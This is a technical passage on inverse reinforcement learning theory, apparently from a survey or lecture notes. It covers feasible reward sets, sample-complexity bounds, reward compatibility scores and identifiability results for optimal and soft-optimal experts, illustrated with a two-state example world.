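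In the two-state world, the true reward has $V=(1,2)$ and a penalty of 0.5 on each wrong action. The formula gives $1-0.5\times1-0.5=0$ for staying in $s_1$ and $1-0.5\times2=0$ for moving from $s_1$. It gives $2-0.5\times2=1$ for staying in $s_2$ and $2-0.5\times1-0.5=1$ for moving from $s_2$. All four values match the true reward. The results for the other rewards from the first section are as follows.

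| Reward | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | Penalty for staying in $s_1$ | Penalty for moving from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The terms in $V$ are potential shaping with $-V$ as the potential, so every feasible reward is a table of penalties plus shaping. A reward in this world consists of four numbers, which the formula rewrites as two values and two penalties. An observer who knows the expert's policy perfectly learns only that the two penalties are not negative. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a deterministic expert, the observer learns that the $S(A-1)$ penalties are not negative and learns nothing about the $S$ values.

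### The distance between two sets

Observers rarely know the transitions or the expert's policy exactly. They estimate both and compute the feasible set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ of the estimated problem. In their 2023 paper Metelli and colleagues measure its error by the Hausdorff distance from the true set $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}}d(r,\hat r),\;\;\sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}}d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

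Here $d$ is the largest difference between two rewards in any single entry. The first term is large if some feasible reward has no close counterpart in the estimate, and the second is large if the estimate contains a reward far from every feasible one. Lindner and colleagues compare their own version of the two conditions to recall and precision. An estimate containing only the zero reward has perfect precision, since zero is always feasible, but poor recall. An estimate containing all possible rewards has perfect recall but poor precision.

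Small errors in the transitions usually cause small errors in the set of consistent rewards. Suppose an observer of the two-state world wrongly believes that moving from $s_1$ reaches $s_2$ only 90% of the time. With $V=(1,2)$ and the penalties of 0.5 unchanged, the formula gives moving from $s_1$ a reward of $1-0.5\times1.9=0.05$ instead of 0, and the other three entries do not change. In general, the entry for $(s,a)$ shifts by at most the error in the next-state probabilities times the largest value of any state.

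Theorists usually restrict rewards to a fixed range, say from $-1$ to 1, and the shifted reward can fall outside it. If the shift is at most $\rho$, dividing the shifted reward by $1+\rho$ brings it back into the range and keeps it feasible, since rescaling does not change which policies are optimal. The rescaled reward is then within $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the original, and Metelli and colleagues prove this bound for the Hausdorff distance. They work with a horizon of $H$ steps, no discounting, and rewards and transitions that may change from step to step. To get $\rho$, they add two errors for each state, action and step, multiply the sum by the number of steps left, and take the largest result. The first error is in the transition probabilities. The second is 1 if the observer is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action, and 0 otherwise. How often the expert takes it does not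 matter, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions.

Metelli and colleagues show that the bound fails if the reward cannot be set separately for each action at each step. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the expert prefers an action that reaches a state $s_+$ with probability slightly above one half, and $s_-$ otherwise, to an action that reaches each with probability one half. Then the reward in $s_+$ must be at least as high as in $s_-$. If the observer's estimate of the first probability falls slightly below one half, the reward in $s_-$ must instead be at least as high as in $s_+$. The true set contains the reward that is 1 in $s_+$ and $-1$ in $s_-$, and the nearest reward in the estimated set differs from it by 1, however small the error in the probability. This is awkward because Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Syed and Schapire all used state-only rewards.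 The bound also fails if every wrong action must be worse by at least some fixed margin, a requirement that would exclude the zero reward. The estimated set can then even be empty.

### How much data the set requires

Metelli and colleagues let the observer query a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state and an expert action for any state, action and step. They prove that any algorithm that gets within Hausdorff distance $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ needs, on some problem, an expected number of queries of at least

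$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac12\log\frac1\delta+\frac15S\Big).$$

The theorem assumes at least 9 states, 12 steps and $\delta\le1/32$. The exponent of $H$ falls to 2 if the transitions are the same at every step. The bound holds even if the observer already knows the expert's policy, so it comes entirely from the need to learn the transitions.

The proof combines two constructions. In the first, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except one action that reaches the good state slightly more often. The expert plays a different action. A feasible reward has to penalise the exceptional action enough to offset its higher chance of reaching the good state, so the observer must identify that action. The good and bad states can differ in value by an amount of order $H$, so a difference in probability of order $\epsilon/H$ shifts the reward by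 about $\epsilon$. Detecting such a difference reliably takes about $(H^2/\epsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ samples per action. Repeating the construction over $A$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps gives the first part of the bound.

The second construction produces the extra factor $S$. The expert's action leads to about $S$ next states with equal probability, and every other action tilts these probabilities up or down in an unknown pattern. The number of clearly different patterns grows exponentially with $S$, so identifying one takes a number of samples proportional to $S$. Planning with a fixed reward requires only the average value of the next state, so most of the pattern can be ignored. But closeness in Hausdorff distance has to hold for every reward in the set, and each detail of the pattern matters for some reward.

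Metelli and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It queries every combination of state, action and step once per round, and stops when its confidence bounds on every entry are below $\epsilon$. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, however, the lower bound is about 134,000 queries and the upper bound is tens of billions. The theorems show how the number of queries grows, but they are a poor guide to how many a particular problem needs.

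### Exploration and recorded data

Few real environments come with a generative model. Lindner and colleagues study an observer that has to explore the environment to learn about it, and asks the expert for advice along the way. In their example, several paths lead to different objects. The expert may prefer a treasure but recommend another path because the treasure is very hard to reach. An observer that does not know how hard the paths are cannot tell from the recommendation what the expert wants.

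Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps a confidence interval for each entry of the reward, which narrows as visits accumulate. In each round it plans a policy that goes where the remaining uncertainty matters most, follows it for some episodes and updates the estimates. It measures accuracy by the performance of the resulting policies rather than entry by entry, since an error in a nearly unreachable state does little harm. In the worst case AceIRL needs on the order of $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ samples, as many as the corresponding method with a generative model. A second bound depends on how much worse the other actions are than the best one. The worst-case bound grows more slowly with $S$ than the lower bound above because the accuracy criterion is easier to meet. Metelli and colleagues point out that this criterion compares the sets of rewards through a reference pair rather than the worst pair, and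 that the rewards AceIRL recovers may fall outside any fixed range.

An observer who has only recordings and cannot explore cannot learn the feasible set, even with unlimited data. If nobody in the recordings ever tries an action, the observer doesn't know where it leads, and whether the expert was right to avoid it may depend on where it leads. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, replace the feasible set with two others. The larger contains every reward that makes the expert optimal under at least one transition model that fits the recordings, and the smaller contains those that do so under all such models. They prove that these are the tightest superset and subset of the feasible set that anyone can learn from the data.

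In the two-state world, suppose the recordings show only the expert, and add 0.2 to the true reward for staying in $s_1$. This new reward is feasible, because staying once and then moving earns $0.2+0.5\times1=0.7$, against 1 for moving at once. But the recordings don't rule out that "stay" leads from $s_1$ to $s_2$, in which case it would earn $0.2+0.5\times2=1.2$, more than moving. The new reward therefore belongs to the superset but not to the subset.

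The subset can be very restrictive. If the recordings come only from a deterministic expert, it contains only rewards for which the expert's action has the highest immediate reward in every state the expert visits. The paper that proposes the subset calls this a "bitter lesson". Such rewards exclude any case in which the expert gives up something now for a later gain, which is much of what makes sequential choice interesting.

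Zhao and colleagues (2024) approach the recorded-data problem through what they call the reward mapping, the function that takes a pair $(V,\zeta)$ and returns the reward in the formula above. Its outputs make up the feasible set, so learning the mapping means learning the set with a label on each member. *Offline Inverse RL* gives their sample bound as $H^4S^2C^*/\epsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors, where the coefficient $C^*$ describes how well the recordings cover the states and actions that matter. The labels are important when a user has to pick one reward.

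### What weaker experts add

The set can also shrink if the observer watches more people. Poiani and colleagues prove that each weaker expert, whose loss of value is known to be at most $\xi_i$, adds a linear constraint on the penalties,

$$\sum_{s}d_{s'}(s)\sum_{a}\pi_i(a|s)\,\zeta(s,a)\;\le\;\xi_i\qquad\text{for every starting state }s',$$

where $d_{s'}(s)$ is the discounted number of visits that the weaker expert $\pi_i$ pays to $s$ after starting in $s'$. The left side adds up the penalties that the weaker expert incurs, which is exactly how much it loses against the optimal one.

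Suppose the agent never moves and $\xi=1$. Starting from $s_1$, it makes the same mistake at every step. These mistakes have a total discounted weight of 2, so the constraint is $2\,\zeta(s_1,\text{stay})\le1$ and the penalty is at most 0.5. In $s_2$ the agent behaves like the optimal expert, so its behavior does not bound the penalty for moving from there. The constraint does not restrict $V$ either, so all the ambiguity from shaping remains. Poiani and colleagues conclude that a weaker expert is most informative if it behaves very differently from the optimal one but does nearly as well.

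All these constraints set upper bounds on the penalties, and none sets a lower bound. A weaker expert can show that a mistake loses little reward but not that it loses a lot, so the zero reward remains consistent with any number of weaker experts. Kim and colleagues, who drop the optimal expert, intersect constraints of the same general kind, and their set also shrinks as they add demonstrators. A lower bound requires a different kind of knowledge, such as an expert whose loss is known to be at least some positive amount.

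Using the extra information requires more data. Poiani and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples of order $q_0^2S\log(1/\delta)/(\epsilon^2\pi_{\min})$, in addition to the usual bound for estimating the set for one expert. Here $\pi_{\min}$ describes how rarely the weaker experts play their actions, and $q_0$ is the largest $\xi_i$ divided by $\pi_{\min}$, which the theorem assumes to be less than 1. A mistake limits the penalties only if the observer sees it, and that takes many samples if the expert makes it once in a thousand visits. Uniform sampling matches the lower bounds if every $\xi_i$ is at most $\pi_{\min}$.

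### Why the set does not scale

All of these bounds grow with the number of states $S$, which makes them impractical for tasks with very many states, such as driving or flying a helicopter. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle such tasks by assuming structure, as in a linear MDP, where the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of $d$ known features. The number of samples needed to learn to plan then depends on $d$ instead of $S$. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that under this assumption, the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set still grows with $S$.

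Their proof uses $S$ states, a single step and two actions. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so a reward is a single number $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, received for taking the first action in any state. If the expert always takes the first action, the feasible set is every $\theta$ from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, that state rules out positive $\theta$ and the others rule out negative $\theta$, so the feasible set is only $\theta=0$. An observer who has skipped even one state cannot tell whether the expert takes the second action there, and the two feasible sets are a fixed distance apart under any metric. Every algorithm with a guarantee therefore needs at least $S$ samples from the expert. The theorem extends to suboptimal experts and to several weaker structural assumptions.

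An efficient algorithm exists if the observer already knows the expert's policy everywhere, but linear structure constrains only the environment and the reward, not the policy. Lazzati and colleagues add that the set is infinite, so no program can list every member. This matters less in a small environment, where the estimated transitions and the formula describe every member, but in a large one nobody has an accurate table of transitions to put into the formula.

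The construction also shows that the feasible set, oddly, ignores how strong the evidence against a reward is. With a thousand equally likely states and $\theta=0.5$, the expert that deviates in one state loses 0.0005 on average. Such a small loss is not strong evidence against $\theta=0.5$, but the feasible set excludes this value just as it excludes $\theta=-1$.

### Scoring rewards instead of admitting them

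Lazzati and colleagues respond by giving each reward a score, its non-compatibility with the expert:

$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r)=J^*(r)-J(r,\pi_E),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the best achievable return under $r$. The feasible set consists of the rewards with score zero. The formula is the min-max loss of the previous section without the entropy bonus, now used to grade rewards one by one and not to find a policy. For an expert whose loss is known to lie between $L$ and $U$, the score is the distance of $J^*(r)-J(r,\pi_E)$ from that interval, and if $L$ is positive the zero reward no longer scores zero.

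They illustrate the score with an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and chooses the muffin. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Neither is feasible, since both rank the cake first, but the first has a score of 0.01 and the second 1. If the first reward had ranked the soup first, its score would still be 0.01, because we can't learn whether the expert prefers cake or soup from seeing them choose the muffin.

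The task then becomes classification: given a reward and a threshold $\Delta$, decide whether the reward's score is at most $\Delta$. The same three researchers first presented an algorithm for this, CATY-IRL, in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024). It first explores the environment with a reward-free method, which collects enough data to plan well for any reward supplied later. When a reward arrives, the algorithm estimates $J^*(r)$ by planning on those data, estimates $J(r,\pi_E)$ by averaging the expert's return over the demonstrations, and subtracts the second from the first. With probability $1-\delta$ every estimated score is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, so the algorithm can misjudge only rewards whose score is within $\epsilon$ of the threshold. A user can lower the threshold by $\epsilon$ to avoid wrongly accepting rewards, or raise it by $\epsilon$ to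 avoid wrongly rejecting them.

The numbers of trajectories that suffice, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows. Here $n$ is the number of rewards to classify.

| Setting | Expert trajectories | Exploration trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, any rewards | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\big(S+\log\frac1\delta\big)$ |
| Finite states, few rewards | $\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac n\delta$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\,n\log\frac n\delta$ |
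| Linear MDP | $\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$ | $\frac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}\big(d+\log\frac1\delta\big)$ |

With finitely many states and arbitrary rewards, exploration takes the same order of samples as estimating the feasible set, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this. The improvement is in the last row, which does not depend on the number of states $S$. Demonstrations require less data than exploration. About 3,500 expert trajectories are enough to score a single reward between 0 and 1 over 20 steps, to within 1 unit of return and with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states.

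Recorded data cause the same difficulty here as before, because $J^*(r)$ may depend on actions that nobody tried. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the best and worst scores over all transition models that fit the recordings. The number of trajectories their offline algorithm needs is inversely proportional to the smallest positive probability with which the recorded policy visits any combination of state, action and step. The algorithm does not yet extend to linear MDPs. A positive threshold softens the bitter lesson by admitting rewards under which the expert must give up something now, but it also increases the error.

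Doubling a reward doubles its score, so any reward passes any positive threshold if it is scaled down enough. For example, optimizing a reward of 0.01 in $s_1$ and 0 in $s_2$ makes an agent do the opposite of the expert. Its score is only 0.01, since the expert's return is 0.01 and the best policy's is 0.02. Lazzati and colleagues consider the ratio $J(r,\pi_E)/J^*(r)$ as an alternative. For this reward the ratio is one half, which reveals the poor fit. The ratio doesn't depend on scale, but it changes when a constant is added to the reward, and it makes sense only for non-negative rewards. They keep the difference, mainly because the rest of the field uses it and it is easier to analyse.

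### Acting on one reward

A user must eventually give a planner a single reward, and the feasible set does not determine which one. Lazzati and colleagues examine properties that might make a reward safe to use. Being in the feasible set is not enough, because a planner given a feasible reward such as zero may return any policy. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one helps little, since real planners return approximate solutions. In the two-state world with $V=0$ and penalties of 0.001, the expert's policy is the unique optimum, but an agent that stays in $s_1$ forever loses only 0.002, so a planner with a tolerance of 0.01 may return that agent's policy. Under the true reward, that agent earns 0 and the expert earns 1. Requiring a low compatibility score is weaker than either requirement, since every feasible reward passes.

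They then prove that even an algorithm that knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly cannot always output one reward close to the true one, where two rewards are close if every policy has nearly the same return under both. Suppose some policy never visits a state that the expert visits. The feasible set contains one reward under which this policy earns 0 and another under which it earns the maximum, $H$. Whatever reward the algorithm outputs, the policy's return under it differs by at least $H/2$ from its return under one of these two.

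This seems to contradict the earlier theorems. Metelli and colleagues proved in 2023 that if two rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every entry, planning with one loses at most order $H\epsilon$ under the other, and that their algorithm brings the estimated set within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Lazzati and colleagues, including Metelli, reply that the guarantee holds for each reward separately. For every pair $(V,\zeta)$ that the true reward might have, the estimated set contains a reward close to it, which can be computed from the pair using the formula. A user can pick out that reward only by supplying the pair. In the two-state world this means supplying two values and two penalties, as many numbers as the reward itself has. The user learns the transitions and which actions carry no penalty from the data.

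So the set removes the ambiguity from the estimation problem but leaves it in the decision. Other methods have the same problem, because the impossibility result covers all of them. For example, an algorithm that returns the maximum-margin reward is no closer to the truth on policies that avoid the expert's states. The set can still settle any question that has the same answer under all its rewards, such as whether to leave $s_1$ when the reward depends only on the state. It can also be used to refute a reward that someone has already written down, which is what Lazzati and colleagues intend CATY-IRL for.

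The set is much less useful to someone who has no candidate reward in mind. Metelli and colleagues leave open how a guarantee on the set relates to a guarantee on one reward selected from it, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show that a well-chosen reward, possibly from outside the set, can work better than an arbitrary member. The other remedy is to collect demonstrations that exclude more rewards. If the same expert acts in several environments, Lazzati and colleagues suggest looking for a reward whose estimated score is at most $\epsilon$ in all of them. Each new environment can only remove candidates, but none of the sample bounds in this section determines whether a given collection of environments would leave just one.

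## The view that identifiability should be established first

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*) and several later groups think theorists should first settle whether any set of demonstrations would be consistent with just one reward. They count a reward as identifiable even if the data don't rule out harmless changes to it, such as adding a constant.

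They point out that an estimator returns a reward even when the reward is not identifiable. Which reward it returns then depends on the tie-breaking rule, the regulariser or even the optimiser's starting value. Two neuroscientists could have unlimited data on the same mouse, fit the same model with different software and publish different accounts of what the mouse wants.

Reward ambiguity matters to someone who wants to predict behaviour under new conditions, though not necessarily to someone who only wants to imitate it. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour is a poor guide to the effect of a new policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in ReL* (ReL is reward learning), name two ways to ensure that the remaining ambiguity is harmless.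 One is to use each algorithm only for the purpose it was designed for. The other is to collect enough of the right data to shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, which requires knowing which data to collect.

### What experiments can and cannot remove

Amin and Singh call reward ambiguity representational if no experiment can remove it, as with positive rescaling and added constants, and experimental if a good choice of environments can. They prove that, for exactly optimal experts with state-only rewards, rescaling and added constants are the only representational ambiguity unless the reward is constant. If two rewards differ in any other way, they lead to different optimal behaviour in some environment. An observer can therefore shift and rescale every non-constant reward so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has 1, and try to identify the normalised reward.

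In the two-state world, one environment is enough, because the expert's behaviour implies $R_2\ge R_1$ and every non-constant reward that satisfies this has the standard form 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$. With more states, the observer must also find where the others lie between these extremes. To do this, the observer can make the best and worst states inescapable and, in every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst otherwise. An optimal agent stays if the state's standardised reward is above $p$ and gambles if it is below. Each new environment can halve the remaining interval for every state at once, so ten environments locate all the rewards to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments needed is logarithmic if the observer may choose any transitions.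 They also show that, if the observer must choose from a fixed list, a greedy choice of the next environment is close to the best possible.

Constant rewards are an exception, because they fit any behaviour, so no number of experiments can rule them out. An agent with zero reward may behave as if it had a non-constant reward, so no algorithm can be right about both kinds of agent. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

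These results are useful to an experimenter who can design the environments, but less so to someone who has only a log of past behaviour in one environment. They also determine a reward only relative to two others, not its absolute size. Behaviour gives more information about the reward when the expert makes mistakes in a known way.

### What a soft-optimal expert reveals

Suppose that the expert is soft-optimal, and that the observer knows the transitions, the discount factor and the weight $\lambda$ of the entropy bonus, also called the temperature. Let $\pi$ be any policy that plays every action with positive probability. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $V$ of the state, $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy for

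$$r_V(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s'),$$

that $V$ is then the optimal value function, bonuses included, and that no reward outside this family has $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy.

The proof uses the soft Bellman equation, in which a smooth maximum replaces the ordinary one:

$$V^*(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\tfrac1\lambda\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^*(s')\big]\Big).$$

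With the reward $r_V$, substituting $V$ into the equation turns the square bracket into $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)$, so the sum is $e^{V(s)/\lambda}$ times the sum of the probabilities $\pi(a|s)$, which is 1. The right-hand side is therefore $V(s)$, and $V$ solves the equation. It is the only solution, because if two functions differ by at most $c$ in any state, the right-hand sides they produce differ by at most $\gamma c$. Two solutions would therefore differ by at most $\gamma c$, then $\gamma^2c$, and so on down to zero. Hence $V$ is the optimal value function, and the soft-optimal policy $\exp\big((Q-V)/\lambda\big)$ is $\pi$.

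For the converse, take any reward $r$ for which $\pi$ is soft-optimal, and let $V$ be the optimal value function for $r$. Then $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')-V(s)$. Solving for $r$ gives $r_V$, which completes the proof.

In the feasible-set formula for an optimal expert, both $V$ and the size of the penalties are unknown. Here each penalty equals $-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, which is known, so only $V$ is unknown.

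Economists reached this point earlier. In their dynamic discrete choice models, an agent always takes the best option, but each option's payoff includes a private shock that the researcher cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, this agent and the soft-optimal agent with $\lambda=1$ have the same values and choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Kang credits the classical identification result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), whose remedy was to fix the payoff of one reference action in advance.

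### Counting what is left

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a reward consists of $SA$ numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy gives only $S(A-1)$ independent numbers. This leaves $S$ free numbers, one per state, which the theorem identifies with the values $V(s)$. A constant $V$ adds a constant to the reward, which never affects behaviour, so only $S-1$ of the free numbers matter.

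In the two-state world with temperature 1, the soft-optimal expert takes its preferred action with probability 0.6225 and the other action with probability 0.3775 in each state. The logarithms of these probabilities are $-0.474$ and $-0.974$. Choosing a value for each state determines a reward, and each of the following rewards produces exactly this expert.

| Reward | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | stay in $s_1$ | move from $s_1$ | stay in $s_2$ | move from $s_2$ |
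|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.948 | 2.948 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped | 0.948 | 0.948 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Log-policy | 0 | 0 | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.474 | −0.974 |
| Contrary | 0 | 2 | −0.974 | −1.474 | 0.526 | 1.026 |

Under the contrary reward, the expert's preferred action has a lower immediate reward in both states, and the expert prefers it only because it leads to a better state. The policy depends on the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, so observing one policy is not enough to separate the two.

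Setting $V=0$ gives the log-policy reward $\lambda\log\pi$, which a cloned policy also yields. With every value at zero, the agent has no reason to look ahead. Because $V=0$ still solves the soft Bellman equation when the transitions or the discount factor change, the agent chooses actions with the same probabilities in every environment. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a myopic expert. Their theorem shows that this assumption is always consistent with data from one environment, so those data can't support it.

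The count also holds when the state is continuous. Cao and colleagues study a one-dimensional system with linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and a quadratic reward, which has six coefficients. The expert's policy is a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the state, so three numbers describe it, and the three coefficients of a quadratic value function remain free. Even the strong assumption that the reward is quadratic therefore leaves half of it undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

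### A second environment or a second discount factor

Suppose the observer sees two experts with the same reward and the same temperature in different environments, or one expert in both. Marking everything in the second environment with a tilde, the theorem gives two formulas for one reward:

$$\lambda\log\pi+V-\gamma PV\;=\;\lambda\log\tilde\pi+\tilde V-\tilde\gamma\tilde P\tilde V .$$

Here $PV$ is the expected next value. There is one such equation for each state and action, so the observer has $SA$ linear equations in $2S$ unknowns. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions $(w,\tilde w)$ that satisfies $w-\gamma Pw=\tilde w-\tilde\gamma\tilde P\tilde w$ for every state and action. Constant functions with $(1-\gamma)w=(1-\tilde\gamma)\tilde w$ always do. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if in every such pair at least one function is constant. The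 other must then be constant too, so the condition holds exactly when the system's matrix has rank $2S-1$, the highest possible. In that case the observer knows $V$, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

Take a second world in which the two actions are swapped in $s_1$, so that "stay" now leads to $s_2$ and "move" leaves the agent where it is. Nothing changes in $s_2$. The matrix, with a row for each state and action and columns for $w(s_1)$, $w(s_2)$, $\tilde w(s_1)$ and $\tilde w(s_2)$, is

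$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&-1&0.5\\1&-0.5&-0.5&0\\0&0.5&0&-0.5\\-0.5&1&0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row gives $w(s_2)=\tilde w(s_2)$, and the fourth then gives $w(s_1)=\tilde w(s_1)$. With these, the first row reduces to $w(s_1)=w(s_2)$. Only constants remain, so the rank is 3, which is $2S-1$.

The reward follows in the same way. In the second world the expert still moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ with probability 0.6225, but now by choosing "stay". The two experts act alike in $s_2$, which forces $\tilde V=V$. The equation for staying in $s_1$ becomes $-0.974+0.5V(s_1)=-0.474+V(s_1)-0.5V(s_2)$, so $V(s_2)-V(s_1)=1$. Putting this into $r_V$ gives equal rewards for the two actions in each state and a reward in $s_2$ that is 1 higher than in $s_1$. This is the true reward up to a constant, recovered without assuming that the reward is independent of the action.

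Changing only the discount factor also works in this world. An expert with $\gamma=0.9$ would pick the better action 71% of the time, while an expert with the log-policy reward would stay at 62%. In the linear-quadratic system, Cao and colleagues find that a second discount factor is always enough. A second discount factor doesn't help where actions don't affect the next state, because every action then yields the same equation. It is also harder to arrange, since an experimenter can build a second maze but can't directly set a mouse's patience. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also state such conditions for three environments.

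Cao and colleagues warn that a system can have full rank and still be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Suppose the second world swaps the actions in $s_1$ only one time in ten. The rank is still 3, but the expert would pick "move" in $s_1$ 60.0% of the time under the true reward and 62.2% under the log-policy reward. Telling the two rewards apart at two standard errors takes about 1,900 visits to $s_1$, even if the observer knows the first policy exactly. With the full swap, the probabilities are 37.8% and 62.2%, and 16 visits are enough.

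Reward estimates are also less accurate for rare actions, because the formula contains the logarithm of the policy. After 10,000 visits to a state, the standard error of the estimated logarithm is about 0.008 for an action the expert takes 62% of the time and about 0.1 for one it takes 1% of the time. The worst mistakes matter most for safety, but the expert rarely makes them, so the data determine their rewards least well.

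### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward cannot depend on the action, one environment may be enough. The formula for $r_V$ must then give the same number for every action in a state. Comparing action $a$ with a fixed action $a_0$ gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a_0)\big]V(s').$$

The two actions give the same immediate reward, so any difference in how often the expert plays them must come from the states they lead to. In the two-state world, the left side for moving against staying in $s_1$ is $-0.474+0.974=0.5$, and the right side is $0.5\,[V(s_2)-V(s_1)]$. The value gap is therefore 1, and the reward gap between the states is also 1, which is correct. Without the assumption, the two states could have had any values.

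Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy exactly when these equations have a solution, and that the solution determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the only functions that all the differences in transition probabilities send to zero are constant. They also relate the second condition to which moves are possible. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state. If transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states, the state-only reward is identifiable if and only if chains of links connect all states. The two-state world meets this condition because the agent can reach both states in one step from $s_1$.

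Chess gives an example of each case. A knight changes the colour of its square with every move, so the squares it can reach next all have the same colour, and links never join white squares to black ones. It would collect a bonus for standing on white squares on every other move whatever it did, so the bonus could not be inferred from its moves, even with a second discount factor. A king can step to squares of both colours, and its reward for every square could be inferred, up to a constant, from its moves if it were soft-optimal. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) had proposed a similar condition in a paper on adversarial IRL, but Cao and colleagues point out that it left the role of the actions unclear and is insufficient on some readings.

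The equations give a partial test of the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state world, the choices in $s_1$ and in $s_2$ each give a value for $V(s_2)-V(s_1)$. If an expert chose $s_2$ with probability 62% in one state and 73% in the other, the two values would be 1 and 2, and no state-only reward could explain its choices. Passing the test does not confirm the assumption, because an expert with the shaped reward, which depends on the action, behaves exactly like the true expert and also passes.

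### An expert that knows when the task ends

An expert with a finite horizon changes its policy as the end approaches, and these changes give information about the reward that an infinite-horizon expert, which follows the same policy at every step, does not provide. Suppose that the agent has only two steps, with the same reward function at both and no reward afterwards. At the last step, the policy depends only on immediate rewards, and the expert picks each action half the time, so the two actions have equal rewards. One step earlier, in $s_1$, it moves with probability 0.6225. Since the immediate rewards are equal, it must prefer moving because $s_2$ is worth 1 more than $s_1$ at the last step. That difference is the reward gap, so two steps in one environment are enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

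Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when rewards on state-action pairs can be identified. With deterministic transitions and a known starting state, a soft-optimal expert produces each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The data therefore determine the total reward of every trajectory, up to a common constant. Recovering the rewards of single steps from these totals means solving a system of linear equations, which has a unique solution only if the possible trajectories are varied enough.

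They draw a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another, and assume that every node is reachable from every other. If the horizon is long enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle in the graph. If such a number exists, the nodes fall into classes that the agent visits in a fixed, repeating order, as the knight alternates between square colours, and the observer cannot detect a bonus for one class if a penalty on another cancels it. A single action that leaves the agent where it is creates a cycle of length 1 and removes the problem. They recommend that the neuroscientist use a maze in which the mouse can sit still. Their algorithm checks the condition in time proportional to the number of arrows.

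Random transitions break the first step of the argument. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues consider a world where every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state's reward is 10 higher than the others'. The expert's actions don't affect where it goes, so it chooses every action equally often, just as it would if the reward were constant. Cao and colleagues give a condition that also covers random transitions, but checking it means listing sequences of actions, and there are about a billion of these with 4 actions and 15 steps.

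Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, avoid the list. They write down the equation

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V_{t+1}(s')-V_t(s)=\lambda\log\pi_t(a|s)$$

for every step $t$ and every state that the agent can be in at that step, and treat the reward and all the values $V_t$ as unknowns. The changes to the reward that leave every equation intact form a linear space. If this space has dimension 1, it contains only constants, and the reward is identifiable. A computer can check this in polynomial time, and the answer depends on the transitions and the starting states, not on what the expert does.

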